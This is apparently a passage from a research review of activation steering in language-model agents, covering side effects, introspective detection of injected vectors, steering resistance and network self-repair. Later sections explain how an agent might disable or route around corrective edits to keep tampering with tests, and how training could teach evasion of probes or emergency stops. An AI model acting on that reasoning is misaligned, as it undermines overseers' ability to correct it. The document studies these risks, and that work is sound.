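Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B gained 40 and 39 correct decisions over the whole test, so they are almost equal on the usual measure. But the interval for Qwen3-4B's target-hit rate runs from 46% to 70%, so the edit might miss the target in most of the decisions it changes. Li and Li had too little evidence to claim a repair, but they did not show that the edit fails. They estimate that confirming a true rate of 58% would take about 245 changed decisions, and the test of Qwen3-4B produced 64.

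The successful claim for Qwen3-8B is also limited. The edit spoiled none of the model's 211 correct decisions, but the router applied it to only six of them. Zero out of six is compatible with a true damage rate as high as 39%. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take at least 59 edited correct decisions with none spoiled, and none of the three models had that many. The premise that an edit spares other behaviour therefore remains untested on the correct decisions that the router flags as errors, where it matters most.

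### Suppressing tool calls

An edit that successfully suppresses a behaviour can still be harmful if that behaviour is sometimes useful. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, tried to stop five models from calling tools unnecessarily. The models began every turn with a heading, such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". The researchers subtracted the average activations at tool headings from those at reasoning headings, and added the resulting vector whenever a model was about to write a new heading.

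The tests covered mathematics problems, where the tool ran code, and questions about current facts, where the tool searched the web. The table shows each model's results before and after the edit.

| Model | Mathematics: calls per question | Mathematics: accuracy | Current facts: calls per question | Current facts: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 → 0.56 | 13.3% → 11.8% | 1.67 → 1.12 | 49% → 39% |
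| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 → 0.35 | 51.0% → 48.3% | 2.05 → 1.50 | 56% → 45% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 2.35 → 0.52 | 46.0% → 43.5% | 1.19 → 1.20 | 59% → 47% |
| Mistral-Small | 1.55 → 0.13 | 76.0% → 65.4% | 1.73 → 1.48 | 62% → 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 → 0.82 | 67.5% → 63.2% | 2.08 → 1.90 | 63% → 49% |

In mathematics, the models made far fewer calls and usually lost little accuracy, although Mistral-Small lost more than 10 points. On questions about current facts, calls fell much less, but accuracy dropped by 10 to 14 points. Chen and colleagues explain that these questions need outside information, which a model cannot work out for itself.

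That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Mistral-Nemo searched as often as before and still lost 12 points. The opposite edit, which removes the component along the same vector, makes models call more tools. It lowered accuracy by an average of 12.2 points on current facts and 4.4 in mathematics, almost the same as the 12.0 and 4.3 lost with the suppressing edit. A shortage of searches cannot explain that loss. Extra calls can cause errors of their own, but some of the loss may come simply from disturbing the activations. Testing random vectors of the same length would help show how much.

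The third task used vague requests, where the agent should ask the user for missing details. The suppressing edit cut the number of questions Llama-3.1-8B asked per request from 3.77 to 1.32, and one measure of the details it recovered fell from 54.8 to 16.3. The opposite edit raised the number of questions to 4.20, but the measure fell even further, to 15.5. Counting tool calls alone would not reveal this loss of detail.

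### Why other behaviour changes

Side effects arise partly because concepts overlap in activation space. Individual neurons are also often involved in several concepts, so editing a neuron labelled "slow" changes whatever else it contributes to.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how common these effects are. They steered three models towards each of about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness or showing initiative, and had another model score the responses for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Side effects appeared in 33% to 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the effects come from what the directions represent and not just from disturbing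 the model.

Many edits made responses more elaborate or more terse, and other scores changed accordingly. This pattern accounted for most of the variation. An edit meant to make a coding agent careful might also make it explain more and take more initiative, which could include making changes nobody asked for.

The side effects between two behaviours often depend on which one is steered. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like this. An engineer cannot predict side effects just by measuring the angle between two steering vectors, because that angle is the same in both directions. In these tests, such measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A small overlap with the direction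 for refusing harmful requests was not evidence that an edit would leave refusals unchanged.

The amount of damage also depends on which way the activations move. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, use "collateral damage" for changes in the readings of other features, rather than for spoiled decisions. If an edit changes the activations from $h$ to $x$, they define it as

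$$D = \mathbb{E}\big[(f \cdot (x - h))^2\big] = (x - h)^{\top} \Sigma\, (x - h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[f f^{\top}],$$

where $f$ ranges over the directions of features other than the target. If many features point roughly the same way, moving the activations in that direction disturbs all of them.

Suppose the target concept lies along the first of three axes, and a change along the second axis does nine times as much damage as an equal change along the third. The activations are $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, and the engineer wants a target reading of 0.6 without changing the vector's length. Shrinking the other two numbers in proportion gives $(0.6, 0.48, 0.64)$, and the damage along those axes is $9 \times 0.12^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.155$. Shrinking only the third number gives $(0.6, 0.6, 0.53)$ and reduces the damage to about 0.073, less than half as much.

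A strong edit, such as adding a large vector, can also produce activations unlike any that the later layers were trained to process. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) found that models became worse at predicting ordinary text as the added vector grew relative to the normal activations, with a correlation of 0.82. The robot arms that failed their tasks under strong fixed edits may have had the same problem.

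### Lost ability, fluency and safety

Raj studied how much a model can change without losing ability. The tests covered seven behaviours, such as flattering the user or refusing requests, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour and direction, Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then tested it on new questions.

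| Allowed loss | Combinations where some edit qualified | Edits that still met both conditions on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

To pass, an edit had to change behaviour reliably and reduce ability by no more than the allowed limit. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 edits still changed behaviour, so most of the failures came from lost ability. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because Raj required the whole confidence interval to stay within the limit, and one point is a narrow margin for tests of 1,200 to 1,500 questions.

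Edits that met a limit could still damage abilities outside the three benchmarks. Edits chosen under the 3-point limit lowered accuracy on school mathematics by an average of 10.2 points. Each test used only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 results showed a clear drop, but the average is still a serious concern. An operator who tests a coding agent only on general knowledge could easily miss a loss in its ability to reason about code.

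The change in behaviour also did not always carry over from one kind of task to another. On multiple-choice questions, Raj could steer models towards or away from making things up. In free writing, where a judge scored this fault from 0 to 4, the average score was 1.86 without an edit and about 2.08 with an edit in either direction, so the edit meant to reduce the fault had, if anything, made it slightly worse.

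The broadest comparison of methods, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models and measured side effects on language, ability and safety. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the edit. Any internal edit that expressed the target concept more strongly than a good prompt also caused more side effects overall. Methods that learned their edit through training usually did better than those that used a simple difference of means.

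Side effects also grew when the prompts changed. Yang and colleagues built edits from English examples and tested them in four other languages. A difference-of-means vector induced its concept equally well, but the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 on a two-point scale. An edited agent given unfamiliar material might likewise keep the intended behaviour but do its other work worse.

Some methods do far more damage. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested an automatic tool that adjusts a model's internal features. Accuracy fell from 66% to 46% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 87% to 73% in a 70-billion-parameter one. Average coherence fell from 4.62 to 2.24 in the smaller model. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. These results depend on the method and strength chosen, and Raj's milder edits avoided such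 large losses.

Edits can also make a model less safe, even when their aim is harmless or protective. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) applied five steering methods to three models and measured the effects on 18 datasets. Social behaviours, such as flattery and favouring particular brands, worsened by up to 76%. Edits meant to reduce false statements also shifted models' political answers, by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Edits that weakened safeguards lowered scores on simple moral questions by up to 26%. These are the largest changes, not typical ones, but they show that testing only the target behaviour is not enough.

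### Limiting the damage

The most direct way to reduce side effects is to edit fewer decisions. Li and Li compared their edits with and without the router. Without it, they edited every decision in which the model chose the kind of action they were trying to correct, including decisions that were already right.

| Model | With router: corrected | With router: spoiled | Without router: corrected | Without router: spoiled |
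|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 13 | 116 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 0 | 42 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37 | 1 | 37 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17 | 1 | 21 | 4 |

The router prevented damage in every model, but it also missed some errors that the edit could have corrected. It is clearly worthwhile for Qwen3-8B, where it avoided 29 spoiled decisions and missed four corrections. For Qwen2.5-7B, it avoided nine spoiled decisions and missed 24 corrections, so it is worthwhile only if a spoiled decision is at least 2.7 times as bad as a missed correction.

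A gate can also work within a single edit. *GAPS* (2026) decides separately for each number in the activation vector whether to change it:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, g\, (m_{\text{sep}} \odot m_{\text{post}} \odot v).$$

Here $g$ is an ordinary gate for the whole token. The mask $m_{\text{sep}}$ selects the neurons whose values differ between examples with and without the behaviour, and $m_{\text{post}}$ selects those that need changing at this moment. Neurons that have little to do with the behaviour, or already have a suitable value, stay unchanged. Raj notes that the paper reports a better trade-off between behaviour and ability with this kind of gating.

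Engineers can also reject edits that change the model's output too much on ordinary requests. Siu and colleagues measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. They discarded any combination of layer and edit strength whose average divergence on the next token was above 0.1. A shift in the probabilities of two tokens from 90% and 10% to 72% and 28% gives a divergence of about 0.1.

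This filter excludes edits that disrupt the model generally, but it can miss a large change in behaviour that ordinary requests rarely trigger. Siu and colleagues used it in their standard tests and still found substantial side effects. For the coding agent, the comparison should include honest repairs, long sessions and cases where the user wants a test changed.

Nguyen and colleagues instead choose the edit that reaches a given target reading with the least damage, using their formula for $D$. Since nobody can list all of a model's features, they estimate $\Sigma$ from its activations on ordinary text. In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as the estimated damage rose, with correlations stronger than $-0.9$. Stronger edits would tend to raise damage and lower accuracy anyway, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that the formula captures the right features. But at the same level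 of steering success, their method gave up to 20% higher accuracy than simply adding a vector, with only 0.9% to 4% overhead when running the model.

It may even be possible to predict some side effects before trying an edit. Ong and colleagues used ordinary, unedited text to learn a matrix $W$ that predicts a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's. They also trained a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering along $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is then

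$$\hat{M}_{ij} = r_j \cdot (W v_i).$$

This forecast can give different answers for the effect of thoroughness on admitting uncertainty and the effect of admitting uncertainty on thoroughness, whereas the angle between two steering vectors is the same in both directions. In the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, it was right 68% to 78% of the time about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. A behaviour's average response to earlier edits was a better guide to which effects would be largest, because some behaviours are sensitive to almost any edit. An operator could use both forecasts to decide what to test first, but would still have to run the tests.

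## Whether agents notice, resist or route around edits

The argument for internal edits also assumes that the agent does not undo them. Several things could weaken an edit or look like resistance to it, and each needs separate evidence.

| What happens | Example in the leap-year agent | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent reports that something has changed its internal state | Reports that appear with the edit but not without it, and before the edit has affected the agent's text |
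| Recovery | The edit makes the agent drift from its task, and the agent returns to it | A return to the task while the edit is still on, compared with an unedited model that reads the same text |
| Compensation | Later layers cancel part of the edit | Measurements of what other parts of the network contribute with and without the edit |
| Opposition | The agent avoids or disables the edit so that it can keep tampering | Actions that weaken the edit, and that become more common when the agent has information about the edit and the edit conflicts with its goal |

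Noticing an edit, resisting it and routing around it can occur separately. An agent might notice an edit and carry on as before. Later layers can also cancel part of an edit even if nothing in the network represents that the edit took place.

### Noticing an edit

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. He built a vector for each of 50 random words by recording the activations for a request to talk about that word and subtracting the average for other words. He added the vector to the activations from just before the question until the end of the answer. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly. The order matters because a model that has already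 written about oceans could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect one. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer is no, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result. Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and then produced only 9 successes in 100 trials.

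An agent in normal use gets no warning that somebody might edit its activations. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested the model had noticed the injected concept. These tests predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the most capable models did best on them, so current models may notice edits more often.

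An edit can also change which outputs a model treats as its own. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as the model's reply, then asked the model about it. The model called the reply an accident. When he also added the "bread" vector to the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. An edited coding agent might similarly describe its new behaviour as its own choice, so an operator could not rely on the agent's account to check whether an edit was active.

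These models notice that something is odd more easily than they identify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers at the layer where detection was highest, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Some of the correct guesses may also have occurred because the injected vector makes a model more likely to write the concept's name.

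Their controls show that a general bias towards "yes" can easily make such a test misleading. At one of the better combinations of layer and strength, the edited Qwen model also said in 29% of answers that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect a real injection more often than it made either of these claims, so bias explains only part of that result. Bias may explain much more in smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that the yes-or-no test did not separate introspection from this bias in Llama-3.1-8B.

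*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections accurately, but asks whether they represent their own state or merely respond to an irregularity and report it. Either ability could let an agent react to an edit, but an agent that can only detect an irregularity cannot tell a correction from an attack or work out which change to reverse.

Some models show internal signs of detecting an edit but do not report it in their answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which normally denied that anything had happened. The logit lens showed clear signs of detection in the middle layers and weaker signs in the final ones. Adding a document to the prompt that argued AI introspection is possible raised the model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while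 false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Since the injections were in earlier text, an agent might be able to detect traces of an edit in its cache after the edit has ended.

Training seems to both create and hide the ability to detect injections. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the base version of Gemma3-27B reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, real detection first appeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. In Gemma, features just after the edited layer respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise produce the answer "no".

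Removing the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations raised its detection rate for edits from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. The study suggests that models trained to deny having thoughts or internal states also learn to deny detecting an edit. An internal edit that weakens refusal could therefore make a model more likely to report other edits.

### Training a model to detect edits

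Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models to report injected concepts. They trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others, adding each concept's vector at one token, in a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The best model detected 95.5% of the edits and named the concept in 71.2%, while no untrained model detected more than 8.1%. None of the trained models gave a false alarm in the main test.

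They explain why this should be learnable by treating detection as a signal in noise. If $\Sigma$ describes how activations normally vary between prompts, the signal-to-noise ratio of an edit $\alpha v$ is

$$\text{SNR} = \alpha \sqrt{v^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} v}.$$

Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 3 along another. An edit of size 3 is three standard deviations along the first axis but only one along the second, where it is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The formula also predicts that detection rises sharply with edit strength. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. A correction that keeps a reading within its normal range should therefore be harder to detect than a large fixed vector.

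The trained models did not learn to recognise edits in general. Rivera and Africa built vectors by other methods and scaled them to the same length. Gemma detected at least 64% of the vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but only 1% to 9% of those built from the main directions of variation in the activations or similar statistics. It also correctly ignored 94% of random vectors.

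Detection did not help the models resist edits either. For 150 factual questions, Rivera and Africa built vectors that pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer. The last two columns give the share of trials in which the model produced that answer.

| Model | Edits detected, before training | Edits detected, after training | Steered to wrong answer, before training | Steered to wrong answer, after training |
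|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

After training, every model was easier to steer, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Strong edits often made the untrained models incoherent, which counts as a failure to steer, so the increase does not show that noticing an edit makes a model give in to it. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained version stayed fluent and often gave the intended wrong answer.

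Detection training also damaged the models. Gemma's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on school mathematics, so it may have had less factual knowledge to help it resist the vector. Nobody trained these models to answer correctly despite an edit, so the experiment shows only that detection alone does not produce resistance. A model might still be able to learn both.

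### Returning to the task during an edit

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied steering resistance, in which a model returns to its original task while an edit is still pushing it elsewhere. They asked five models to explain everyday subjects, such as how to organise a closet. While a model answered, they added the direction of an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature to its activations at every token. For each feature, they chose a strength at which the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100, because a weak edit had little effect and a strong one produced nonsense.

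In one example, an edit pushed Llama-3.3-70B towards the topic of body positions while it answered a question about probability. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. A second language model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to optics, so the edit still had some effect.

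An answer counted as resistance only if the model explicitly restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers with an edit and improved its score in 3.8%. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. No model restarted in the 7,892 answers without an edit. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its rate of resistance from 3.8% to 14.8%. Coding agents often have instructions to check their work, which might have a similar effect.

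The researchers also looked for features involved in recovery by comparing answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting the 26 features they found to zero reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while the rate was 4.2% when they zeroed similar random features instead. The main result is unlikely to be chance, but most recoveries still happened without the 26 features. A repeat on new questions had only about 240 answers per condition, so its fall from 5.0% to 3.8% was a difference of three recoveries.

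Reading its own off-topic text can make the model restart its answer, even if it doesn't detect the edit. McKenzie and colleagues copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers into an unedited copy of the model, as if it had written them. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. The edited model restarted in only 2% to 3% of matched cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. The edit therefore makes a successful recovery less likely, although this comparison left out questions where the edited model had corrected itself early.

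This control does not explain how the model stays on topic after restarting while the edit is still active. The new, relevant text may keep it on topic. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave the edited model a relevant opening as long as the text it had written after a restart. Its continuation scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 without the opening. The text the model had written on its own after restarting scored 54.5. They conclude that recent text explains about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from internal changes that counteract the edit. Selection could also explain some of it, because all 447 restarts in this test had already led to a better answer, while the continuations were not selected this way.

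These edits were distractions, and the model recovered by returning to the user's request. A corrective edit to the leap-year agent would push it towards that request, so there would be no off-topic text to trigger a restart. The tendency to return to the request might even help the correction. But if the user had told the agent to make the tests pass by any means, an edit towards honest repairs would conflict with that instruction, and the tendency could work against the edit.

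The researchers also removed abstract features from the test because models have difficulty recognising abstract steering as abnormal. Most corrections target something abstract, such as honesty or caution, so explicit recovery may be rarer with them. However, the study did not count silent recoveries, so the 3.8% would exclude an agent that returned to tampering without saying so.

### Compensation inside the network

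Other parts of a network can weaken an edit without any change in the agent's text. Most of the evidence comes from ablation, in which researchers remove a part's output or replace it with something else. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. In one example, when they replaced the output of layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the original answer, and some later layers that normally suppressed that answer suppressed it less. The model had not been trained with parts randomly switched off, so such training does not explain the compensation.

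In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured the same effect, known as self-repair, for individual attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied widely between tokens, from almost none to enough that the score rose after the removal.

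Part of this comes from simple arithmetic. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the vector by a number $S$ that measures its size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller too and everything left counts for slightly more. If $D$ is the change in the head's direct contribution, the score changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,D.$$

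With a score of 10, a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02 and $D = -0.5$, the score changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. The rescaling recovers 0.19 of the lost 0.5, even though no later part of the model has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that such rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. They also found a few neurons in later layers that normally counteract a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. They think self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

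Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it mostly does. In their account, some parts of the network always act as counterweights to others, and removing a part merely releases the counterweight. To test this, they did not just remove a signal but varied it in steps. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the answer. They then scaled the signal in those neurons by $\lambda$, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and $-1$ reverses it. For a later part $r$, the contribution to the right answer was roughly

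$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

If $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$, the part contributes $-2$ normally, $+1$ when the signal is removed and $+4$ when it is reversed. The part follows the same straight line throughout, but someone who compared only the normal and removed states would think a backup had switched on.

Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked. But they chose parts already linked to words for truth and falsehood and measured only one token of each answer, so the result does not rule out the more varied causes that Rushing and Nanda found in ordinary text.

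If compensation usually works like this, an operator can allow for it. For example, if counterweights cancel 30% of an edit's effect, making the edit about 1.43 times as strong restores the intended effect, because $1.43 \times 0.7 \approx 1$. An operator who measures the dose-response curve in the complete agent doesn't need to know the percentage, because the curve already includes the compensation. But the response in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment stopped being linear once the signal was more than fully reversed, so this correction may fail for strong edits.

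Backups are harder to deal with if an engineer edits only the parts that seem important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for them by removing the main attention heads for a task and measuring which other heads then became more important. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 at ranking eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, while ordinary one-at-a-time removal scored 0.60. The undiscovered copies of the maze network's goal could cause a similar problem without responding to the edit, because they already carried the information.

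None of these experiments measured how much of a steering vector an agent's network cancels over a task. Self-repair may also help an operator by limiting the damage from an edit's unintended effects.

### Why an agent might oppose a correction

A network can compensate for an edit without having any goal, but an agent that plans towards a goal could have a reason to stop an edit. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, sets out the argument. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. An agent that chooses actions by their expected results would not normally do so, because it judges a change to its goal by the goal it has now. If it expects to achieve $V_{\text{keep}}$ with its present goal and $V_{\text{edit}}$ after the edit, both measured by the present goal, it has reason to prevent the edit whenever

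$$V_{\text{keep}} - V_{\text{edit}} > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of preventing it. Suppose the coding agent's goal really is to make as many tests pass as possible. It expects 90 tests to pass if it can tamper and 60 if an edit stops it. If disabling the edit takes effort worth five tests, it gains 25 by doing so. The agent does not need fear or a separate wish to survive.

One proposed remedy is to compensate the agent for the loss so that it is indifferent to being edited. If being edited earned the agent a bonus worth 30 tests, both outcomes would be worth 90, and it would have no reason to resist. With a bonus of 40, it would have a reason to bring the edit about, perhaps by tampering on purpose. Even with a bonus of exactly 30, it would have no reason to keep the editing software working. Soares and colleagues did not find a version that met all their requirements.

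The argument assumes that the agent represents the coming edit, can take an action that affects it, and pursues a goal that extends beyond its present step. Current agents may not meet these conditions. A network trained to predict good next actions, for example, might have no such stable goal. An internal edit also differs from an off switch because the edited network still chooses the next action. If the edit fully replaces the goal, it also removes the motive to resist. Resistance is more likely before the edit begins, or when the edit changes only part of what drives the behaviour.

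No experiment seems to have shown an agent strategically opposing a corrective internal edit. Lindsey's models reported injections because he asked them to, and the models Rivera and Africa trained became easier to steer. Llama-3.3-70B returned to the user's question rather than to a goal of its own. According to McKenzie and colleagues, nobody has yet tested whether models resist steering towards honesty, harmful content or behaviour related to being evaluated.

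The lack of such an experiment is weak evidence that agents would cooperate, because these studies gave the models no way to switch an edit off. Researchers could test this directly by telling a coding agent that a probe triggers an edit and giving it access to a file that controls the probe. If the agent changed the file more often when the edit threatened its goal than when an equally disruptive edit did not, that would be good evidence that it opposed the edit.

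### Learning to avoid edits during training

An agent can also learn to avoid corrections because doing so earned more reward in training. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied this in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, using an external intervention, an emergency stop. In one task, a supervisor stops a simulated lander if it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground, so it avoided every stop but never landed.

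Pronovost and colleagues explain this by considering all the policies that minimise interventions. If $\phi(s, a)$ is the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, training minimises the average $\phi$. When the supervisor intervenes at every departure from the best action, only the best behaviour achieves this minimum. But many policies achieve it when the supervisor prevents only one particular mistake, and most of them may be useless.

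Their solution uses the agent's earlier policy $\pi_0$ to choose among these. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(-\phi(s_t, a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t) \,\|\, \pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later steps count. The second term penalises large departures from what the agent did before, and $\omega$ sets its weight. A lander that could already partly land then learned to land without triggering the stop. For an agent whose original policy contains the fault, though, staying close to that policy could also preserve the fault.

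A conditional internal edit could create similar pressure. Suppose a probe triggers an edit whenever it detects that the coding agent is about to tamper with a test, and training continues with the edit in place. If undetected tampering still earns reward, training favours forms of tampering that the probe misses, even if the agent doesn't know about the probe. The resulting drop in edits would look like better behaviour, just as the hovering lander had a perfect record of avoiding stops.

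Training can cancel a fixed edit even more directly. If the software adds $\alpha v$ to a linear layer's output, lowering the layer's bias by $\alpha v$ restores the original output exactly. With a bias of 1 and an edit of 2, training could lower the bias to $-1$, which brings the sum back to 1. If the operator later switched the edit off, the output would be $-1$, which is 2 below its original value. As with Wu and Tang's edit against cheating, this is a risk only while the weights can change, for example if the operator trains the agent's next version with the edit running.

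Whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions depends partly on its training algorithm. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes indoors or do more valuable work outside, where people sometimes have to carry it in from the rain. Suppose indoor work is worth 4, outdoor work is worth 10 if the robot finishes it, and people interrupt 70% of its trips. An algorithm that averages what happens values going outside at $0.3 \times 10 = 3$, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Q-learning values each state by the best action available there, so it values going outside at 10, because finishing the work remains the best action even if people often prevent it.

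Langlois and Everitt extended this analysis in 2021 to cases where something changes an agent's chosen action before it takes effect. They found that some algorithms ignore such changes, while others learn to avoid the ones that reduce reward. An internal edit acts earlier, on the computation that chooses the action, so these results do not apply to it directly. Developers usually train coding agents on the result of a whole attempt, so any reward lost because of an edit affects the training. An agent could therefore learn to avoid edits, much as the robot learns to stay indoors under the averaging algorithm.

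## Edits compared with retraining and with instructions

The last of the six premises is that an internal edit works better than retraining the agent or giving it an instruction. An edit could pass every earlier test and still fail this one, because a sentence in the prompt might correct the fault just as well with much less work. Few studies have tried all three methods on the same fault in an agent, so much of the evidence comes from simpler tests in which a model only has to write about a given subject.

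### Four corrections for the same fault

The closest match is the study of software teams whose agents do each other's work, in which Yang and colleagues compared their graded edit with the prompt examples, second-model check and fine-tuning described earlier. The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table counts the individual agent runs in which an agent overstepped its role, over the same 1,200 tasks.

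| Correction | ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B | MetaGPT with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 987 | 423 |
| Examples in the prompt | 389 | 261 |
| Check and retry | 257 | 203 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 196 | 247 |
| Graded edit | 132 | 114 |

The edit did best in both ChatDev and MetaGPT. Fine-tuning came second in ChatDev but did worse than checking and retrying in MetaGPT. The comparison probably favored the edit, because fine-tuning used only runs in which agents kept to their roles, while the edit's probe was also trained on runs in which they did not. Training the model to prefer the good runs over the bad ones would have been a fairer test. The models were also small, and a larger model might have needed only a clearer instruction.

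### Writing about a given concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompts, fine-tuning and edits on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method had to make a model work the concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A second language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), for addressing the request ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

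$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and an answer with 0 points on any of the three scores 0. An answer that talks about bridges but ignores the user's question therefore scores 0. The table gives average scores for edits at layer 20 of two Gemma-2 models. The last row shows a newer method from *Steer Like the LLM*, tested on the same benchmark.

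| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
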